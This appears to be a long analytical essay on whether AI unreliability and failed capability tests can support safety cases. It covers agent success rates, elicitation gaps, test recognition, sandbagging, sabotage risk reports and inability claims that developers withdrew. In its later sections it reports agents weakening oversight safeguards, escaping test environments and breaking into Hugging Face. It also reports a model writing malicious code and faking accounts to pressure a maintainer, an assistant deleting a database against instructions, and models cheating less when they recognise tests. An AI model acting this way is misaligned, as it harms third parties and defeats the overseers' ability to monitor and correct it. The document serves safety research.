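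The gap was still open in AI research in October 2026, at least for work that requires a new idea and sound judgment about experiments. It probably closed sooner in hacking partly because an intrusion gives quicker feedback than research does.

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. She judges that Anthropic had probably already passed its "dramatic acceleration" capability threshold, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. People can choose the questions and reject bad results while models do much of the rest, so a model's failure to complete a research project without help gives little assurance that it won't greatly accelerate AI development.

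## Observation of AI systems in real use

In a test, evaluators choose the tasks, a program usually scores the answers, and the model works alone. At work, people give models vaguer tasks that are part of larger projects, and step in when something goes wrong. If models are much less reliable at work than in tests, a safety argument based on unreliability could stay valid for longer than one would predict from benchmark trends.

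### Success rates inside AI companies

The most detailed records come from two OpenAI reports titled *Research acceleration*, the first published in September 2026 and the second on 18 November. The September report describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. For that report, an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need.

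EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November results. On tasks of two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

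These rates are low for models that can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests about half the time, and they have risen more slowly than METR's time horizons. Under the half-life model, halving the error rate would have raised March's 23% and 13% to 48% and 36%. The October rates are slightly lower than that, so the error rate fell by slightly less than half in seven months. At that pace, horizons would double about every seven and a half months, compared with about 3.6 months in METR's latest results. Another seven and a half months at the slower pace would still raise the October rates to 68% and 59%.

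Other companies have published less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and concludes that people remain involved although models are automating some components. Anthropic measures the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds.

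### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that the figures from OpenAI and Google show the benchmark forecasts to be badly wrong. Naam takes scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converts them into METR-style time horizons. For the leading models on 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The central estimates of the real horizons are about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

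A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take roughly a year and a half at METR's latest pace. If the gap also applied to harmful tasks, an unreliability argument would hold for about that much longer.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections: the index may be a poor measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks in real use may be impossible. Impossible tasks would especially distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks researchers handed over were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%.

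The 80% horizon is also the wrong measure for a safety argument, which depends on the long tasks a model completes only occasionally. The table shows rough estimates of the difference. They come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes long.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October |
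|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 5% | 16 hours | 190 hours |

On this curve, the 80% horizon hardly moved, much as Naam found, while the length of tasks that agents finish one time in twenty grew about twelvefold. The bottom row is very uncertain because it extends a curve through two points far beyond the data's eight-hour limit. But within the data, success did rise proportionally more on the longer tasks, which a developer who watched only the 80% horizon would have missed.

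Researchers' choices could explain part of the pattern. If they give agents only the long tasks that look suitable, agents will succeed more often on those tasks than they would on long tasks in general. This makes the figures a poor guide to how well agents would do an average week's work. The figures may be a better guide to misuse, since an attacker can also choose targets and methods that suit the model.

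### Consistency from one run to the next

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, offers one explanation for why AI agents' reliability lags behind their benchmark scores. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Each model attempted every task five times.

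The paper defines twelve measures of reliability. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. A task the model completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, even though the team turned off random sampling wherever the settings allowed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Many models also did worse when the team merely reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

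Unreliability is a serious problem for a company that wants an agent to handle refunds without supervision, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can retry. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, then in five independent runs it has a 3% chance of succeeding every time and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

One result also weakens the premise that failures are seldom repaired. When the team made tools fail at random with 20% probability, most models did almost as well as when every tool worked. However, a failed tool usually returns an error message, while a false assumption doesn't. The study used benchmark tasks, with one scaffold for each benchmark, so it can explain some of what happens in real use but doesn't measure it.

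### The people who use the agents

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave its agents between March and October, so its success rates do not isolate improvements in the models. Such a change could bias the rates up or down. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of routine jobs and 20% of hard ones, and nine jobs in ten are routine. Its overall success rate is 74%. If a better model succeeds at 90% of routine jobs and 40% of hard ones, but researchers now give it equal numbers of each, the rate drops to 65%. Researchers who learn to avoid an agent's weak points can also raise its success rate without any change in the model. Grouping tasks by length removes only some of this bias.

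Users are becoming more ambitious in how they use AI agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The number of active users grew more than fivefold, and over 10% of users now run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

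People also rescue agents that would otherwise fail. In the September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Agents working with people therefore completed more than twice as many of these tasks as they did without help.

The choice between these rates depends on the threat. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes may have nobody to correct it, so the rate without help is more relevant. A criminal group can correct its agent as OpenAI's researchers do, so a safety case for misuse that relies on the lower rate leaves out the corrections an attacker can make.

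### Harmful use and incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The agent did most of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

Anthropic named the model's invented results as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The model overstated its findings and sometimes reported access it did not have, so the attackers had to check its results. This is good evidence that errors hinder long attacks. But the campaign still succeeded against some targets, and the model is now more than a year old. A safety case that predicted only a low success rate per target might have been correct even though the attackers got what they wanted.

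During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the institute and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access and was running without its cyber safeguards. AISI published its investigation in October and said that no harm resulted.

In this episode, the model took several connected steps towards a harmful end without losing track of its aim, though the episode does not show that it could have completed a damaging attack. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often stated that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

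OpenAI also discovered that month that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to EconoTimes, the company reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

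These cases are relevant to an unreliability argument even when the agents failed at their assigned tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring an agent's behaviour throughout a task, because most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent could fail to finish an attack but still disable an alarm, which would make the next attempt easier.

Some harm doesn't require a long chain of steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recounts how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to. An unreliability argument offers no assurance against this kind of accident, because the error itself does the damage and a less reliable agent would be more likely to make one.

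### Missing cases and missing totals

Records of real use include only what somebody noticed and chose to report. A developer can examine activity on its own service, but not how people use models they have downloaded. Attackers have little reason to publish their results, and victims may not know that the attacker used an AI system.

Attempts that go unnoticed can make models look less capable than they are. Suppose attackers make 110 attempts, of which 10 succeed. If defenders notice half of the failures but only one of the successes, because successful intruders are better at staying hidden, they will record one success in 51 attempts, a rate of 2% when the true rate is 9%. Models will instead look more capable than they are if successful attacks cause obvious damage and failed attempts leave no trace.

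Even a complete count of incidents would not give a success rate without the number of attempts. The 80 alleged escapes at OpenAI would be a rate of 8% if they came from a thousand test runs, but 0.0008% if they came from ten million. A rising number of incidents may also reflect wider use. If attempts grew fivefold while the chance of success halved, the number of successes would still be two and a half times as high.

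OpenAI's success rates have a similar gap, because the charts in the September report leave out sessions whose outcome OpenAI's classifier could not determine. If a fifth of all sessions were unclear, a measured success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. The unclear sessions may also differ from the rest, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a research idea is good.

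When a developer argues that a model can't cause a harm because nobody has seen it do so, the strength of the argument depends on how many people have tried. If 300 independent attempts had all failed, and the developer had seen every one, the model's success rate would probably be below 1%. If there had been only three attempts, even a model that succeeds half the time would have a one in eight chance of failing all three.

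## Why a failed test is weak evidence of inability

A model can fail every attempt at a task in testing and still be able to do it. The testers may have tried too few times, given it poor tools or stopped it too early, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. For years, companies gave these possibilities little weight. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, calls their reasoning "safety-through-incompetence". Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify releasing their models.

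### What a run of failures can show

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the usual 95% upper bound on its success rate p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

Drug researchers use this bound, known as the rule of three, when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero recorded cases do not show that a drug is harmless. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

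If a model fails 100 attempts out of 100, its success rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within 23 attempts and about a 95% chance within 100. A thousand attackers who each try once will succeed about 30 times. Because of how the bound is calculated, a run of failures of any length can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker who tries as often as the testers did will succeed at least once.

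Many dangerous-capability tests have far fewer than 100 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten runs on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, a result compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Showing that a success rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row. At $10 a run, roughly the average in one of AISI's studies of hacking tasks, that would cost $300,000 for a single task.

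The bound is also too low if the attempts aren't independent. A hundred runs might consist of ten runs on each of ten tasks. If a model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, those hundred runs are no more informative than ten, one per task, and the model might be able to do up to 26% of tasks of that kind. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't lower that figure.

### Forecasting successes too rare to observe

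Testers can learn more from a failure if they can measure how close it came to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to measure this for requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A model that refuses a request once may comply on one of the next thousand tries. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

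Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least as high. They extended the line to predict the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

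When the team used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for forecasting the single most effective request, 72% were that close. In those settings 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a standard bell curve. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case, since it could separate a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

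The method assumes that the test requests resemble those people will make after release, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. In most of their experiments, they could calculate the probability of a given answer directly from the model. This isn't possible for an attack on a network, where a run of many hours may yield only a pass or a fail.

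Forecasting success over many attempts at one task is closer to what an unreliability argument needs. Researchers commonly measure how the share of solved tasks grows over a few attempts and then extend the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that such forecasts can be badly wrong, because the pattern over a few attempts may differ from the pattern over thousands. The researchers got more accurate forecasts by estimating how the chance of success varies between tasks and devoting more of their trials to the hardest ones.

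Kazdan and colleagues assume that every task has a fixed chance of success above zero, which means that enough attempts will eventually succeed. Their method therefore can't show that a task is impossible for a model. The fixed chance also excludes agents that learn from their failures, which may succeed sooner than forecast.

Newer methods aim to estimate rare behaviour with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately less safe version of a model, then adjusts the results to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports estimates that agree closely with direct sampling, but does not validate them for much rarer events. These methods mainly forecast how often a model will do something it already can, so they are less useful for judging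 whether it could complete a long attack with better tools.

### Better tools

Tools can change a test result far more than sampling error does. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. About two months later, researchers gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could retry.

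Differences in elicitation and scaffolding usually affect results less on ordinary software tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study that compared light and heavy elicitation of Claude Sonnet 3.5. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects results for the same models with different scaffolds.

| Model | Task | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up |
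|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Exploiting software flaws | 5% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Repairing software | 33% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Repairing software | 23% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | Repairing software | 73% | 78% |

The narrow gap for Claude Opus may mean that stronger models need less help from their scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart thought this might happen as developers trained models to act as agents. But a model that already scores 73% has less room to improve, and the comparison mixes two versions of Opus.

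A gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would make the statistical bound far too low. Under the half-life model, going from 5% to 71% requires the error rate to fall nearly ninefold. Suppose a developer has seen 100 failures in 100 runs, so the success rate is at most 3%. If an attacker then finds an equally large improvement, the upper bound rises to 67%. Even if the developer had seen 1,000 failures in 1,000 runs, it would rise to 51%. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from trying better tools than from repeating the same test.

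No single scaffold reveals everything a model can do. In *ReCreate* (2026), GPT-4o tried to repair 300 software faults with each of five scaffolds. It repaired 147 with the best scaffold, but 184 with at least one of the five. It repaired only 52 with every scaffold.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a better scaffold can raise scores. The scaffold can make a model more dependable on tasks it sometimes completed before, or let it complete new kinds of task. The 37 extra repairs in *ReCreate* could be a mixture of both, since using five scaffolds also gives the model five attempts, but either kind of gain weakens a safety argument that relies on unreliability.

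### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent can use on a task. This did little harm when models stopped making progress early. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that models released around November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

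Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Many attackers could afford a larger budget, since AISI's runs each cost less than $60 and Irregular's runs on a few of its hardest challenges cost nearly $100 each. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI notes that this required no particular technical skill from the operator.

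AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for software and hacking tasks grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Token limits are therefore especially misleading for long tasks, because a fixed limit stops the longest tasks first.

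Success rates that fall with task length are the main evidence for an unreliability argument, but a token limit can produce the same pattern in a model that rarely makes mistakes. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer who stopped every run at 10 million might conclude that models make too many mistakes to finish long attacks, when the models had only run out of tokens.

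The leading models' 80% time horizon on AISI's hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget per task was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A low token limit can therefore lead a developer to underestimate a model's present ability and set the safety case's end date too late.

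A larger computing budget doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that agents gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. A score that has levelled off as the budget grows is better evidence of a limit than one that is still rising, though a new scaffold might raise it further.

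### Fine-tuning and improvements after release

A model's abilities can also grow after its developer has finished testing it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways to make such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, including tool use, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several answers, and training on new data. They estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gains. Most of the improvements were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

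In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved an agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using only eight hours of computing on a specialised chip and no outside help. An attacker who can easily tell whether an attempt worked can improve the agent repeatedly.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous outsiders could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained further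 versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

Scores rose substantially on several biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The gains in hacking were small, and every version scored zero on the simulated networks unless the team gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in agent work, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon. Extra scaffolding and other techniques never added more than four percentage points. The elicitation gap is therefore not always large, and the team had evidence that fine-tuning would not quickly make this model reliable.

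Retries were more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that 367 attempts per challenge would solve 75% of a set of professional-level challenges. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The team also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the model. The team had limited training data, used simple scaffolds, and had not tried restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI removed from the original training data. Outsiders can keep working on all three, and OpenAI can't withdraw the copies they have, so the inability argument for gpt-oss has to hold indefinitely.

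### Models that recognise tests

Testers can fix poor tools and small budgets if they notice them, but it is harder to correct for a model that behaves differently because it has recognised a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Each model's score was roughly the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

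A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, but some models raise the possibility unprompted. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on a study by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, that used fictional scenarios threatening a model's goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%.

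Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

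*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) found a larger effect in one new model. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may still fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line hinted at what the test measured.

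These experiments measured conduct, but an inability argument relies on tests of dangerous skills, where the corresponding worry is that a model might underperform on purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which several leading models could lower their scores when instructed to, and models that were better at following instructions were more prone to do so. This shows that models can hold back, but not that they do so without being told to.

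If a model held back, the 3/n bound would not apply to its real ability. A thousand deliberate failures would look like strong evidence of a success rate below 0.3%, but would show only how the model behaves when tested. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying.

### Can tests set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A success proves that the model has an ability, but after a failure nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better scaffold or more training would have changed the result. A model with part of each skill a task requires might also learn the rest from information it receives during the task. Testers also can't look for dangers they haven't thought of.

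One reply is that a safety case only needs to establish a limit on what certain people could make the model do during a certain period, not on everything it could ever do. A developer can support this much smaller claim with three assumptions: the testers are at least as good as the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, the testers can fine-tune it, and the deployment window is short.

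Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this reply. They agree that tests could in principle assess misuse if testers outperformed attackers, for instance because only the testers could fine-tune the models or use versions without safety training. But they thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 would overlook important threats or fail to get the models' best performance.

The first assumption is plausible for amateurs but hard to defend for states, whose abilities are secret. It may also be getting harder to satisfy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that fast development and rising computing costs were putting pressure on testers while models were becoming harder to measure.

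Fine-tuning gives testers an advantage over attackers only until the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, because attackers can then fine-tune it too. Fine-tuning can expose a hidden ability when people have examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but it is much less useful for finding an ability that no person has, because nobody can supply the examples.

A short window gives outsiders less time to invent better tools, although GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% took only about two months. It doesn't protect against a large computing budget, since an attacker can use 100 million tokens on the day of release. The only protection against that is to test with at least as large a budget as an attacker could use.

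The reply therefore succeeds only in a fairly narrow set of cases. It can support a limit on misuse of a well-guarded model by people with fewer resources than the testers. This requires that scores have stopped rising with the budget and that the developer leaves a margin for new tools. The limit is only as credible as those conditions, and it gives no reason to think the model lacks the ability altogether.

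A failed test is much weaker evidence of inability when the concern is an AI system acting on its own. Testers would then have to be better at drawing out the system's abilities than the system is at using them, and the system might have a reason to hide them. The danger can also begin before deployment. According to Axios, OpenAI's models, acting on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, while OpenAI was still testing them for safety.

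## The record: inability claims that developers made and withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy of its kind from an AI company according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy set capability thresholds and promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached one. Each new release came with a claim, stated or implied, that the model was still below the thresholds. Anthropic has since given up several of these claims. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave up similar claims over the same period, but Anthropic's documents record the changes in the most detail.

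### Weapons

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 wording, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use such a weapon. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under its baseline safeguards, on the grounds that none was close enough to the threshold to need stronger ones.

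The evidence came largely from proxy tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one field, it had not designed the tests to show the safety margin the policy then required, a sixfold increase in effective training compute. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

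In early 2025, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need stronger safeguards, but warned that models in the near future might. About three months later, it released its next major model, Claude Opus 4, with the stronger safeguards. Anthropic reported at the time that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. The company could no longer rule out the danger, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold.

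That was enough because Anthropic had the burden of proof. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under baseline safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The inability claim therefore ended without anyone showing that the model was dangerous. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the safeguards before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

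The new safeguards included filters that block certain answers about weapons, monitoring for attempts to bypass them, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had replaced an inability argument, which requires no such safeguards, with a control argument.

The length of a weapons project still matters to the new argument, but the argument now relies on the user failing to get enough answers past the filters, not on the model making mistakes. Anthropic tries to stop people from getting the long series of answers that would take them through a whole project, rather than a single common fact such as the formula for sarin. Its main worry is therefore a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the filters again and again.

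The control argument later failed in a way that an inability argument could not have. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters for eleven months, a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the lapse when it assessed the risk in February, and it revised that assessment for the worse.

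OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the same precautionary step within about three months of Anthropic. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it reserves for models with "high" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level for weapons, which is set below the threshold. It added safeguards while it continued to evaluate the model.

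The later trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models had no clear effect on novices' laboratory work, but it could not rule out a substantial effect. So although the result might suggest that the three companies acted too early, it would not have justified going back to the inability claim.

OpenAI faced a similar decision about hacking a year later. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. In AISI's tests on the simulated network Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which suggests that OpenAI was right to hesitate.

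### From unreliable models to models that cannot hide

Anthropic relied on unreliability much more directly when it assessed misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) asked whether the model might sabotage the company's work, for example by secretly tampering with safety research. Its case included three general claims:

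- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially when it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- It could not dependably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The first argument relies almost entirely on AI unreliability. Anthropic supported it with capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and experience with similar models. It concluded that this evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require undetected "extended, high-reliability execution", and less reassuring about other routes to harm.

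METR reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might be doing what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which Anthropic's tests would not necessarily reveal. METR thought this was unlikely to cause serious sabotage, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. METR's agreement therefore relied in part on model weaknesses that Anthropic's argument also relied on.

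Anthropic had also stated the conditions under which the pilot would cover later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Both were already in use when Anthropic published the pilot in the autumn of 2025, so by then the argument had expired for the newest models.

In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report uses "limited reliability on complex tasks" to support only the third of its main claims, that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment. The first two claims concern what Anthropic expected based on earlier models and training, and what the assessment found. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens its case on sabotage in the same way. Anthropic was now arguing mostly that the model was trustworthy, and it cited unreliability to argue that the model had not faked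 the evidence.

Even that smaller role was becoming harder to defend. METR's central estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was 12 hours, and METR (2026) used this estimate in its review of the sabotage report. "Tens of minutes" no longer describes the task length at which the model starts to struggle, though a model that finishes 12-hour software tasks half the time may still be unreliable at sabotage.

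Six months later, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again put an inability claim first. Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which broadly means skill at doing harm unnoticed. The claim is about secrecy, so it could hold even for a model that finishes a week's work without an error.

A model's secrecy can fail over a long task in much the same way as its accuracy. Suppose a plan needs 50 hidden actions and people have an independent 1% chance of noticing each one. The model then goes unnoticed about 60% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if the chance of noticing each action is 5%. As with per-step accuracy, a modest improvement in the model's ability to hide would greatly increase its chance of success. Defenders can also lower that chance by watching more closely, whereas they can't raise the model's error rate that way.

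Anthropic's supporting case goes well beyond Claim 1. The company argues that hidden, severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic thinks its other defences are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist, so its case depends a good deal on the model being bad at hiding it.

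Anthropic says in the section's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is notes.

Claude Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the assessment, created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer during AISI's test in July 2026. This shows that the model was willing to deceive over several steps, but it does not refute Claim 1, because AISI found out what the model had done.

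Outside checking of the claim has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

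In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this kind of inability directly. They reasoned that a model would need two skills to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while hiding them from its developer. It would have to get around oversight, and it would have to understand its own situation well enough to use that knowledge. They tested the first skill with five tasks and the second with eleven. They argued that a model that failed the tests was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. No leading model of the time showed a worrying level of either skill.

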